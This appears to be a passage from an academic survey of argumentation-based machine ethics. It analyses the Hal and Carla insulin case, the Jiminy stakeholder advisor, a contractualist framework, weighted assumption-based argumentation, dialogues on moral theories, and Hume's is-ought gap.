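When neither has money, Carla cannot replace the insulin and Hal cannot compensate her, so no argument counters Harm. The morally correct order ranks the two lives equally, so Harm's attack on Survival succeeds and Hal should leave the insulin.

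When only Carla has money, the Harm argument fails because she can buy another dose. The Cost argument still attacks the Survival argument, but the attack succeeds only if her freedom ranks at least as high as Hal's life. A sacrificial Hal ranks them that way, so he would die rather than make her pay for another dose.

When only Hal has money, both can survive if he compensates her. Only a selfish Hal refuses, because he ranks his own money above her life.

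When both people have money, they can both survive no matter who pays. The morally correct value order ranks neither person's freedom above the other's, so Compensation and Replacement defeat each other, which gives two preferred extensions. Hal should take the insulin in both extensions, but he may choose whether to pay.

The first verdict depends on Harm attacking Survival without Survival attacking Harm, which lets Harm win although the two lives rank equally. But the critical question about side effects would support an attack by Survival on Harm, since Hal dies as a side effect of leaving the insulin. With that attack added, there would be two preferred extensions, and either choice would be morally correct. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the two outcomes as equally good when they discuss legislation. There may be reasons to favour Carla, such as that the insulin is hers or that killing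 is worse than letting someone die, but the model includes neither ownership nor the distinction between killing and letting die.

### When Hal does not know whether Carla has money

Hal knows how much money he has but not how much Carla has. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore have him evaluate the arguments for every situation he might be in. They count an action as justified under a value order only if every resulting preferred extension supports it. They then classify actions as follows:

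- If the morally correct order justifies an action, it is *obligatory*.
- If that order justifies no action, an action that another order justifies may still be permissible. It is *excusable* under the self-interested order, *praiseworthy* under the noble order and *supererogatory* under the sacrificial order.
- If only the selfish order justifies an action, it is prudentially correct but morally impermissible.

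Suppose Hal has money but does not know whether Carla does. He is obliged to take the insulin, because the morally correct order supports taking it in either case. Compensating Carla is morally required if she has no money and optional if she has some. Only the selfish order would justify refusing to pay in both cases. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that he should compensate her. If he knew that she had money, he could keep his own without blame.

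Suppose Hal has no money. Under the morally correct order, he should take the insulin if Carla has money and leave it if she has none, but he cannot tell whether she does. The noble order gives the same answers, so it does not help. Taking the insulin is excusable because the self-interested order supports it in both situations, and leaving it is supererogatory because the sacrificial order supports that in both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it would be too demanding to expect Hal to die when his death might only save Carla some money.

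Adding the missing attack, from Survival to Harm, would change this verdict too. Taking the insulin would then be required when Carla has money and acceptable when she has none. The claim that Hal ought to compensate her when he can rests on the same ground, so taking the insulin would be more than excusable.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also use "supererogatory" in an unusual way. The word normally describes an act that fulfils a duty and goes beyond it, as in Paul McNamara's analysis. In their model, a sacrificial Hal fails to do what morality requires if it turns out that Carla could have replaced the insulin. They accept this, and say that their "praiseworthy" is closer to McNamara's meaning.

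The method treats all situations that Hal cannot rule out alike, because the model contains no probabilities. It makes no difference whether he is nearly sure that Carla is rich or nearly sure that she is penniless.

### Prudence, morality and law

"Hal ought to take the insulin" can have at least three meanings. A prudential ought considers only Hal's interests, a moral ought considers everyone whom the action affects, and a legal ought comes from a legal system with authority over him. In this model, the selfish order gives the prudential ought and the morally correct order gives the moral one. For the legal ought, Atkinson and Bench-Capon ask what law a legislator should pass if the law has to treat citizens equally and lead to the best available outcome. They test four proposals:

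1. *People in Hal's position must take the insulin.* If only Hal has money and he refuses to compensate Carla, she dies. The law also favours Hal when only one of them can live.
2. *They may take it only if they pay.* A penniless Hal dies even when Carla could easily have bought more.
3. *They may take it, and must pay if they can.* This always leads to one of the best available outcomes. But when both have money, it makes Hal bear the cost.
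4. *They must take it, and must pay if they can.* The outcomes are equally good, but the law favours Hal when neither has money and Carla when both do.

No proposal is both even-handed and reliable. A strictly even-handed legislature can only permit Hal to take the insulin and permit him to pay, and then has to trust him not to be selfish. A legislature with less trust in its citizens might reasonably choose the third law. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard this choice as a political decision.

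The case also yields principles of the kind Hare described. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and pay. If he has none, he may take it or leave it. Separate principles for all four situations would be useless to Hal because he cannot tell which situation he is in, while a single principle would ignore whether he can pay. A modeller could turn the first principle into a defeasible rule for a default theory, giving the rule a source other than the modeller's intuition. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon extracted the principles by hand and give no general procedure for deciding how much detail to keep.

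### Simulating Hal, Carla and the State

In *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney present a program in which Hal and Carla each build arguments and choose their own actions. They first had to refine the model, because the simpler version allowed arguments that made no sense in the story. For example, Hal could have bought insulin at once, so they added whether the shops were open. They also distinguished good health from critical health, and having just enough money for insulin from having more than enough. These changes gave each person 16 possible conditions, or 256 for the pair.

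The program evaluates each agent's arguments in order of the values they promote and checks each argument for three risks: the action might lead to a state the agent wants to avoid, the other agent might not cooperate, or the action might look good now but lead only to worse states later. An agent can dismiss a risk if the other agent also has a reason to avoid it and no better reason to accept it.

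In the published run, both agents are selfish and have money. Hal takes the insulin while the shops are shut. When the shops open, neither agent acts, because each would rather the other paid. Carla buys insulin only once her health becomes critical. The test for dismissing risks causes this dangerous delay. Hal ignores the risk to Carla's health because she has a reason to prevent it, and Carla ignores it because Hal has one too.

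Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the simulation otherwise confirmed their analysis. When neither agent had money, one of them died. When both had money, Hal paid only if he was noble or sacrificial.

Chorley and Bench-Capon, in *Modelling State Intervention*, added the State as a third agent. It could give insulin to someone who had none and fine someone who took another person's insulin without paying. It valued its citizens' lives, their money and its own funds. The three agents ranked values differently, so no single audience could evaluate all the arguments. Chorley and Bench-Capon therefore simulated each agent's reasoning separately. With a selfish Hal and a selfish Carla, the results were as follows.

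| The State's ranking | Neither has money | Hal only | Carla only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, own funds, citizens' money | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin |
| Lives, citizens' money, own funds | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin |
| Own funds, lives, citizens' money | does nothing | fines Hal | Carla buys insulin | fines Hal, Carla buys insulin |

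A State that ranks lives first can save everyone, but Carla never buys insulin, even when she can afford it, because she knows the State will not let her die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with free prescriptions in the British health service, where the government later introduced charges for people who could pay. If Carla wrongly believed the State put lives before its own funds, she would rely on it and die.

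Hal never compensates Carla, even when he knows he will be fined. A fine larger than the compensation would give him a reason to compensate her, but only if he had enough money for the larger fine to matter. Another remedy is to add respect for the law to the citizens' values and have Hal rank it high enough. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a well-meaning State may hinder the development of a moral sense, because Carla no longer depends on Hal's unselfishness. The simulation gives little support to that claim about people, since the programmers fixed both agents' rankings in advance. Designers can still use it to see what a given set of rankings leads to when several agents act on them together.

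### Where the moral ranking comes from

All the moral verdicts about Hal depend on the morally correct order, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon supply themselves. They rank life above freedom because nobody can exercise freedom without being alive. They rank Hal and Carla equally because, when we consider the case in the abstract, we don't know which of them we might turn out to be.

The first reason shows that Carla should rank her own life above her own money, since she cannot spend money when she is dead. But Hal's case for taking the insulin requires ranking *his* life above *her* money. That ranking follows only if the two lives rank equally, so the defence depends heavily on the second reason.

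The second reason rules out favouring Hal or Carla merely as individuals, but it allows giving weight to their different positions. Someone who might turn out to be either of them could want a rule that lets owners keep their medicine, perhaps because people would otherwise stop keeping spare doses.

Ranking life above freedom is also more plausible when freedom means having money for insulin. If freedom included control over one's own body, the same ranking would support taking a kidney by force from someone who could live without it. The ranking also requires Hal to take the insulin when Carla can replace it, whereas many people would say only that he may take it. Under equal treatment, his life counts as much as anyone else's, so he may not give it up to spare her the expense.

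A designer can change the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that choosing the relevant values is part of formulating the problem. Some researchers have taken them from psychological theories, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but lists made for a single problem are still common. Adding ownership or bodily control as a value would change the insulin case, and the designer would also have to justify where the new value ranks. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also note that they treat the common good as the sum of individual goods, which leaves out goods such as equality.

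### Duties, rights and utility

Instead of treating duties and rights as more values, a designer can give them their own argument schemes. Green, in *Deontological Argumentation Schemes*, points out that the conclusions of practical reasoning schemes use "should" in a prudential sense. Her schemes conclude that an action is forbidden, obligatory or permissible. They include the following:

- *Duty*: the agent has a duty not to do something, and doing x amounts to doing it ⇒ x is forbidden.
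- *Right to do*: the agent has a right to do something, and doing x amounts to doing it ⇒ x is permissible.
- *Negative right*: someone has a right to be free of a burden, the agent is obliged to respect that right, and x would impose the burden ⇒ x is forbidden.
- *Positive right*: someone has a right to a benefit, the agent is obliged to ensure it, and x would provide it ⇒ x is obligatory.

Her critical questions are whether the situation is exceptional and whether a more important duty or right applies. In one example, eating meat is forbidden because it amounts to harming animals, which people have a duty not to do. An opponent might reply that avoiding starvation is an exception, or that the right to choose what to eat takes precedence.

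Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish a prudential "should" from a moral one by the value order that an audience applies, and the sentence "Hal should take the insulin" is the same in both cases. Green's schemes include the moral status in each conclusion, so a program can represent the claim before comparing it with others. This matters because she wants to analyse real arguments, where a speaker may leave the conclusion unstated.

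The duty scheme also yields an argument that the insulin model left out. Breaking into Carla's house and taking her insulin amounts to theft, so it is forbidden even if she could easily replace the insulin. Hal can reply that the situation is exceptional or that his right to life takes precedence. But the schemes do not determine whether it does, so the modeller still has to supply a priority order. The schemes also take duties and rights as premises, whereas Hare wanted moral norms to be conclusions of the reasoning.

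One scheme, for distributive justice, has a different kind of conclusion, about what a person may receive. If other people have a right to the same treatment as someone, and giving her a benefit would be inconsistent with that right, then it is forbidden for her to receive the benefit. Green's example is the claim that bankers' very high pay is unjust. This conclusion leaves open who should change the pay, so an agent would need something like the bridge rule to get from it to an action by an employer or a government.

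Green had earlier written schemes for utilitarian arguments. Such a scheme requires premises about the size and probability of an action's benefits and risks, premises about the risks of not doing it, and a premise that no alternative has greater overall utility, before the action can be concluded to be obligatory. The practical reasoning scheme could represent the argument that genetically modified crops would feed people and so promote human welfare, and the counterargument that they would damage the environment. But neither argument would have a place for the claim that the benefits outweigh the damage. The utilitarian scheme makes that claim an explicit premise, which an opponent can attack, though it leaves the calculation to the modeller.

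Green and Crotts, in *Argument Schemes for AI Ethics Education*, return to the insulin case with a robot, Halbot, that breaks into Carla's house to steal insulin for Hal. Their healthcare scheme covers benefit to the patient, harm, justice, autonomy, privacy and hidden motives. Saving Hal and his claim to equal access to insulin count in favour of the theft. The possible harm to Carla and the violation of her autonomy count against it. The scheme does not determine how much weight Carla's autonomy has, so the person using it must supply a last premise, the "ethical justification", to explain which side prevails.

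Replacing Hal with a robot also removes the excuse that Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave him. They excuse Hal for taking the insulin when he has no money and does not know whether Carla has any, because it is unreasonable to demand that he give up his own life. Halbot has no life to lose, so if it ranks Hal's life above Carla's, it is favouring the person it works for, and its designers need a separate argument for that.

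## Weighing the claims of several people and principles

Halbot's designers could not justify taking Carla's insulin without saying how much her claims weigh against Hal's. A milder form of this problem arises for any machine that serves a household, because the people in it want different things. Giving the machine one value order for everybody ignores the disagreement, while giving it one order per person produces several verdicts, only one of which it can act on. Designers can instead compare people's complaints pairwise, decide whose rules take priority in which situations, assign weights to the facts of the case, or let the parties argue about which moral theory to adopt.

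### Reasonable rejection as a contest between arguments

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is permissible if we can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, turn this test, known as contractualism, into a contest between ASPIC+ arguments. Scanlon places three conditions on a reason for rejecting a principle:

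- It must be *personal*, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the principle affects. The loss of a landscape that nobody will ever see gives no one a complaint.
- It must be *individual*. It concerns what the principle would do to one person, and not the total welfare of a group.
- It must be *generic*, so that anyone in the same position could give it. Loss of privacy qualifies, but a private grudge does not.

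The program uses two numbers to find the reasons that meet these conditions. ValProp(i, v, p) is the weight that person i gives to fact p as promoting or violating value v. ValLimit(i, v) is i's tolerance, the lowest weight at which i would raise the matter. A reason enters the debate if ValProp(i, v, p) ≥ ValLimit(i, v).

Wyner and Zurek devised this kind of filter for a different purpose. In the ASPIC+ version of their model, a person will discuss a fact only if it passes the filter for every value, each person has their own arguments, and the group accepts only what everyone accepts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues find this too cautious. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The owner has an argument against swerving, so a group that requires unanimity might accept neither option, although the pedestrian's claim is obviously stronger. Marcos-Vidal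 and colleagues therefore test each value separately, so one fact can supply several reasons, and put everyone's reasons into one graph.

Each argument in the graph concludes either that the machine should perform the act or that it should not, and normally contains one person's reason under one value. Its other premises are undisputed facts that make the complaint legitimate. For example, they prevent someone from objecting merely because the act would injure somebody else. The program attaches the weight of each reason to the last rule in its argument. When two arguments conflict, it compares these weights, but it never adds weights together. The grounded extension gives the verdict.

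### The secret cigarette

In the paper's example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to disclose the secret. The example considers only privacy and autonomy, and sets the limit at 2 for both people and both values. They give the information these weights:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
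|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The filter removes the partner's privacy reason, which falls below the limit, and admits the other three. The program then applies four rules:

- A person owns the information and would not be the one receiving it ⇒ that person has a privacy concern.
- A person has a privacy concern and finds the information sensitive ⇒ do not disclose it.
- The owner has consented ⇒ the previous rule does not apply.
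- A person would receive the information, and it matters to that person's autonomy ⇒ disclose it.

The smoker's autonomy reason passes the filter but supports no argument, since the smoker would not be receiving the information. This leaves the smoker's argument from privacy, with weight 3, and the partner's argument from autonomy, with weight 2, which holds that the partner could make better-informed choices after hearing about the cigarette. The partner's attack fails because 2 is less than 3, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented, the third rule would have undercut the privacy argument, which would have failed even with weight 100.

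### Ties, numbers and exaggeration

If the partner's autonomy also weighed 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the program would reach no verdict. A contractualist could conclude that the assistant may either keep the secret or reveal it, since neither person has the stronger complaint, but the program does not derive that permission. An assistant that does nothing until it has a verdict will keep the secret, so in practice a tie favours the smoker.

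Suppose that ten relatives would learn about the cigarette, each with an autonomy reason of weight 2, while the smoker's weight stays at 3. The program builds ten arguments for disclosure, and the smoker's argument defeats every one of them. The result would be the same with a thousand relatives. Contractualists accept this result, and many see it as an attraction of the theory, because people with minor complaints can never combine to impose a serious burden on one person. The result is easier to accept when one person's life is at stake against a thousand headaches than when the weights are 3 and 2, but the framework uses only the order of the weights, so it treats both cases the same way.

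Equal claims are harder to handle. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or ten, and each life has the same weight, the framework returns a tie. Scanlon himself argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the larger group should be saved, because an additional person could object to a principle under which their presence made no difference. A modeller could follow him by counting people only when the strongest reasons on the two sides are equal.

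The framework also does not add up the burdens of a single person. Suppose the partner has asthma, so that the cigarette also matters to his health, with weight 2. He now has two arguments of weight 2 and loses with both. Scanlon's second condition rules out adding different people's burdens together, but it gives no obvious reason to ignore that one person bears two. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave arguments with more than one moral reason to future work.

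If the partner's autonomy weighs 2 but he reports 4, his argument wins. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list this as a limitation, since people can misstate their preferences to control which attacks succeed. Contractualists would also object that, if complaints must be generic, their strength should depend on what disclosure or secrecy does to anyone in the partner's position rather than on how strongly this partner says he feels. Relying on reported weights also penalises modest people, since a self-effacing partner who reported 1 would drop out of the debate.

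A tolerant person can also lose to someone with a weaker reason. If the smoker's limit for privacy were 4, the filter would remove a reason of weight 3, and the partner's reason of weight 2 would prevail unopposed.

In practice, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set the weights or infer them from context. That would stop people from exaggerating, but the designers would then have to judge how much a stranger's privacy matters. They acknowledge that the link between a heavier weight and a reasonable rejection is still informal. The program also gives its verdict at once, without the replies and revisions of a real negotiation. Because it judges one action at a time, it cannot account for the combined effect of keeping a dozen secrets from the same partner.

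### The Jiminy advisor

Personal weights are less natural when some of the parties are not individuals. A smart speaker has to satisfy its users, its manufacturer and the law, and it is hard to say what numerical weight privacy has under the law. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) represents each stakeholder by a set of norms. Regulative norms create obligations, permissive norms make exceptions to them, and constitutive norms classify facts, such as what counts as doing business in a country. The advisor looks for a recommendation that is free of conflicting obligations.

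In the main example, a smart speaker has collected data that point to a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

- *Law*: the manufacturer's device ought to comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway ought to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- *Users*: a device that collects data ought to protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a threat ought to report it.
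- *Manufacturer*: a device that finds a threat ought to collect data without the users' permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The example stipulates that protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law, reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission. Collecting the data also conflicts with complying with the law and with the GDPR. Considered separately, the law's norms recommend compliance, the users' norms privacy, and the manufacturer's norms collecting the data. Jiminy has three steps for resolving such a dilemma, and uses each later step only if the previous one has not resolved it.

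1. *Combine the arguments.* Jiminy puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph. There are two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker ought to collect data and report the threat, and in the other it ought to protect privacy.
2. *Combine the norms.* Arguments may now use norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm says that registration counts as doing business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires compliance with the GDPR. This new argument attacks the one for collecting data, which makes compliance with the law defensible again. There are now three extensions: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; collect data and report the threat; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy.
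3. *Rank the stakeholders.* Jiminy has its own norms for deciding whose norms take priority. Because the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. Because there is a threat, the law outranks the users, who would otherwise outrank the law. Only the first extension survives, so the speaker ought to comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat.

The users still influence the outcome when the law ranks first. The obligation to report comes from them, and it survives because the law's argument defeats their other demand, for privacy.

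The second step makes the dilemma worse in this example, but it resolves the dilemma in a variant that Liao and colleagues also give. The variant replaces the GDPR norm with a legal permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The permission applies only because the manufacturer's norm classifies the company as doing business there. Since permissions outrank obligations, the permission defeats the users' demand for privacy, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the speaker ought to comply with the law and report the threat. This conclusion follows only if the permission also defeats the manufacturer's demand for data, which is puzzling, because a permission not to protect privacy is no reason against collecting data. Otherwise, the speaker ought to collect the data without permission.

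In an earlier version of the advisor, described in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), a smart home detects that a teenager has been smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The law provides an argument for calling the police, while the parents and the manufacturer have arguments against it. The child claims that the marijuana is medicinal. If nothing contradicted this claim, it would undercut the law's argument, and the first step could settle the case because no argument for calling the police would remain. In the paper, an observation refutes the claim, so the conflict remains. The 2019 system resolves it with a fixed ranking of values that has legality at the top. Under one of the system's two methods for comparing sets of values, the house calls the police. The later version drops the fixed ranking and ranks stakeholders only in relation to the situation.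 Both versions reject majority voting.

Stakeholders may regret pooling their norms, as when the manufacturer's norm about registration supplied the missing step in an argument against its own demand for data. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, concede that stakeholders cannot control how Jiminy uses their norms. They propose a version in which a software representative of each stakeholder chooses what to argue in a persuasion dialogue. Alternatively, stakeholders can agree to accept the first step of Jiminy's procedure that gives an answer, so that Jiminy combines their norms with a rival's only if the earlier steps fail.

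If the first two steps fail, the verdict depends on the norms that rank the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues take these norms as given and say that where the norms come from depends on the field of application.

### Weights on facts

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) try to avoid ranking either the parties or the principles. They start from assumption-based argumentation, in which every inference rule is strict and anything open to challenge is an assumption. Here the assumptions are ethical principles and the conclusions are actions. Only the facts of the case have weights of their own.

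In their example, a care robot offers medication to a patient who needs it but refuses it. The rules are:

- There is a risk of harm, and the robot acts beneficently → give the medication.
- The patient refuses, and the robot respects autonomy → do not give it.
- The robot gives the medication, and the patient refuses → the robot does not respect autonomy.
- The robot does not give it, and there is a risk of harm → the robot does not act beneficently.

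On a scale of 0 to 10, the risk weighs 7 and the refusal weighs 9. A derivation has the weight of the weakest fact it uses, so the argument for giving the medication, which uses the risk, weighs 7, and the argument for not giving it, which uses the refusal, weighs 9. Each argument extends to an attack on the opposing principle. Both attacks use both facts, so each weighs 7.

If the program can't ignore any attacks, there are two solutions. The robot either gives the medication, following beneficence, or withholds it, following autonomy. The user can also set an inconsistency budget, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a chosen weight. With a budget of 7, a third solution keeps both principles, but then the robot ought to both give the medication and withhold it, which is impossible. The user can therefore learn from the budget how large the conflict is, but not how to resolve it.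 To get a recommendation, Baldi and colleagues compare the weights of the two actions. Withholding the medication has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so they "slightly" recommend withholding it, and leave a human free to overrule the robot.

The recommendation depends on a figure of 7, which the paper assumes for illustration. The paper describes the patient's condition as 90% severe, with mental capacity reduced by 80%. It reports elsewhere that the risk-assessment system that would supply the figure rates such a patient's risk at 95%. If 9.5 replaces 7, the comparison favours giving the medication.

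Leaving the principles unweighted also does not make the program neutral between them. Comparing 7 with 9 counts one point of danger as equal to one point of reluctance. A designer who thought danger mattered more could reverse the advice by rating danger on a steeper scale, without changing the principles. The model also treats the patient's reduced mental capacity as raising the risk, but still gives the refusal full weight. Mrs A.'s doctor, by contrast, had to ask whether anaemia had made her refusal unreliable.

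### Arguing about the moral theory itself

*Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a debate in which participants decide which moral theory should govern their society. A moral theory here is a set of rules with a priority order. Starting from an initial theory, participants propose alternatives, a choice function selects one, and the process repeats until nobody makes a proposal. The choice function compares theories by their value to each person. One way to calculate a theory's value to a person is to find its grounded extension and add up the value to that person of every rule used in the extension's arguments.

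The paper's example has a high earner, a tax evader and a low earner. Three proposals compete to replace the current rules:

| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Harsh penalties for evasion, subsidies for the poor | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Shorter sentences for evasion, subsidies for the poor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

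A choice function that maximises total utility selects harsh penalties. Maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, selects shorter sentences because they leave nobody with a utility below 2. An impartial choice function draws a proposal at random, with equal probability. The draw favours no person, but someone can improve a theory's chances by submitting several versions of it.

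Governatori and colleagues say that Pareto efficiency selects the amnesty. By their definition, however, a theory is Pareto optimal if no other would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and all three proposals meet that condition. The amnesty is the only proposal that improves on the current rules without making anybody worse off, since the other two each leave the high earner a point worse off. Judging proposals against the current rules protects whatever people already have, and under the amnesty only the tax evader gains.

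The paper also states that a dialogue ends with the best theory anyone has proposed if the theory in force is always among the next round's proposals. This is true for total utility and for maximin, because neither the total nor the lowest score can fall from one round to the next, but it is not true for Pareto efficiency. Suppose the first round offers harsh penalties and the amnesty. Neither is better for everyone, so the choice function may select harsh penalties. The second round offers harsh penalties and the current rules. Again neither is better for everyone, so it may select the current rules. If the dialogue stops there, it ends with a theory that the amnesty would have improved on without making anyone worse off.

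John Rawls, whose work inspired the maximin option, argued that people would choose such a rule if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Governatori and colleagues include the rule but do not try to model his argument for it.

### Numbers, comparisons and who sets the weights

The four systems differ in what they count, what they compare and whose judgement they rely on.

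| System | Do numbers count? | What does it compare? | Who supplies the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractualist framework | no | the order of different people's weights | the people affected, or designers |
| Jiminy advisor | no votes | stakeholders' priority in the situation | whoever writes the ranking norms |
| Weighted assumptions | not in the version with examples | the strength of facts | a risk-assessment system and whoever rates the refusal |
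| Dialogues on theories | only with total utility | utilities, or no comparison between people with Pareto | whoever assigns the utilities and picks the choice function |

In the example of the ten relatives, if disclosure lowers the smoker's welfare by 3 and secrecy lowers each relative's by 2, total utility favours disclosure, because the relatives' combined loss of 20 exceeds the smoker's loss of 3. If everyone is equally well off to begin with, maximin favours secrecy, as the contractualist framework does.

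Maximin and the contractualist framework disagree when people start from different positions. Suppose that one policy would reduce a rich person's holdings from 13 to 10, and the only alternative would reduce a poor person's from 3 to 1. If weights measure losses, the rich person has the stronger complaint, because the rich person would lose 3 and the poor person would lose 2. Maximin protects the poor person, who would otherwise end up with 1. A modeller can bring the two closer by giving more weight to losses suffered by people who have little, and Scanlon's test does not forbid this.

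Jiminy's stakeholders are roles, so ten relatives with the same norms would all belong to one stakeholder, the users. The number of stakeholders behind an argument can still affect its priority, because of a quirk in how priority is defined. To compare two arguments, Jiminy sets aside the stakeholders they share and checks whether the rest on one side outrank the rest on the other. The argument for complying with the GDPR uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while the argument for collecting data uses only the manufacturer's. Setting aside the manufacturer leaves the law on the first side and no stakeholders on the second, so the first argument takes priority even if Jiminy's norms rank the manufacturer above the law.

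Baldi and colleagues implement a version of weighted assumption-based argumentation in which several ignored attacks count only as much as the heaviest of them. Their general definition also allows the weights to be added, in which case many small conflicts could together exceed the budget for ignored attacks.

Comparing people also requires assumptions about the scales they use. Total utility requires a common unit. If the low earner's scale is twice as generous as everyone else's and the modeller halves those scores to correct for it, the totals for harsh penalties, shorter sentences and the amnesty become 5, 5 and 6.5, so the amnesty now wins. Maximin requires only a ranking of who is worse off, and the contractualist framework only a ranking of whose complaint is stronger, so replacing the smoker's 3 with 300 would not change either result. But both still require placing different people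 on one scale, and neither provides a way to establish that one person's 3 is more than another's 2. Pareto efficiency avoids such comparisons, so it often doesn't settle which proposal to choose.

People who supply their own numbers have a reason to exaggerate. The partner can inflate the weight of his autonomy, a participant in a dialogue can overstate how much he would lose under a theory, and a patient may get a higher rating for the same refusal by refusing more forcefully. Having someone else set the numbers removes that temptation, but whoever sets them may also have an interest in the result. For example, a manufacturer that writes Jiminy's ranking norms decides when its own norms override those of the users and the law.

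## Moral facts, objectivity and the step from "is" to "ought"

Whoever supplies the weights and rankings, each of these systems has to get from facts about a case to a conclusion about what somebody ought to do. One simple rule that does so is:

- Suffering rule: doing a would cause suffering ⇒ one ought not to do a.

A doctor can check the rule's condition by examining a patient, but no examination would show that its conclusion is right. To know what would justify the rule, a designer first has to decide whether it is a moral claim that the program reasons from or a rule of inference that lets the program move from one claim to another.

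### A premise or a rule of inference

Suppose a care robot is about to change the dressing on a patient's burn, and doing so will hurt the patient. Let s stand for "changing the dressing will cause suffering" and c for "the robot changes the dressing".

If the rule is a premise, the designer can write it as s → O(¬c), and the program derives O(¬c) from it and s by modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and p to q. All the moral content is in one statement, which people can deny, defend or qualify. A designer who adds this statement is committed to its truth, and therefore to the view that such statements can be true.

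A strict conditional also permits contraposition. If the hospital's regulations establish ¬O(¬c), meaning that the robot may change the dressing, a program using the conditional would infer that changing it will not cause suffering, and would infer the same about every other authorised procedure.

As a defeasible rule of inference, the suffering rule licenses inferences only from its premise to its conclusion. In ASPIC+, modellers normally add the contrapositives of strict rules but not of defeasible ones. The drawback is that a rule of inference is neither true nor false, so nobody can assert or deny it in the program's own language. An opponent can still undercut it in a particular case if the rule has a name that arguments can refer to. A designer who adopts the rule commits to the practice of treating suffering as decisive until a counterargument appears. The rule is not part of logic,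 because someone indifferent to other people's pain may be cruel without making any logical mistake.

Prakken and Modgil describe an arrangement with the advantages of both. The modeller writes "if s, then normally O(¬c)" as a premise and supplies one general defeasible rule for applying such premises. People can dispute the premise, it cannot be used to infer ¬s from ¬O(¬c), and the rule of inference contains no moral claim about suffering.

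A reasoner has to use some rules without first stating them as premises. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the tortoise accepts p and "if p then q" but refuses to accept q until Achilles adds the premise that q follows from them. The tortoise then demands another premise linking all of these to q, and so on without end. But the rules a reasoner uses without stating them can be rules like modus ponens, which have no moral content.

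### Hume's gap and Prior's counterexample

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that moralists pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Philosophers often generalize this complaint into Hume's law, the claim that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion.

In 1960, Arthur Prior published a counterexample to Hume's law, which says that non-moral premises alone never entail a moral conclusion. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, since "p or q" always follows from p. If this conclusion is moral, a non-moral premise has entailed a moral conclusion, and Hume's law fails. If it is not moral, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not*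 common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral conclusion, so Hume's law fails in this case too.

No agent could use both inferences. It would believe the "either-or" sentence only because tea-drinking is common, and it could reach the conclusion about New Zealanders only by supposing that tea-drinking is not common. In ASPIC+, an argument that combined the two inferences would have contradictory premises and would not belong to any extension. But Hume's law concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, whether or not anyone could use the inference, so Prior's example shows that the law needs a better formulation.

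In 2010, Greg Restall and Gillian Russell defined descriptive and normative sentences by considering what happens when all the facts stay fixed but the standard for picking out the best possible situations changes. A sentence is *descriptive* if no such change ever turns it from true to false. It is *normative* if, whenever it is true, some such change would make it false. For example, "Changing the dressing will cause suffering" is descriptive. "The robot ought not to change the dressing" is normative, because under a different standard the best situations would include changing it.

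They proved that a consistent set of descriptive premises never entails a normative conclusion:

1. Suppose the premises did entail the conclusion. Take a case in which all the premises are true. The conclusion is then true as well.
2. Because the conclusion is normative, some change in the standard makes it false.
3. Because the premises are descriptive, they remain true after that change.
4. So there is a case with true premises and a false conclusion, which contradicts the supposition.

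Prior's "either-or" sentence belongs to neither class. If tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever the standard. If it is rare, the sentence can be true only because of its second half, which a change in the standard can make false. Prior's dilemma assumed that every sentence is either moral or non-moral, but this classification has a third group. Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) places Hume's law in a family of similar results. For example, no set of particular facts entails a universal generalisation, and no set of facts about the past entails a claim about the future. The gap between "is" and "ought" is therefore less peculiar to morality than it may seem.

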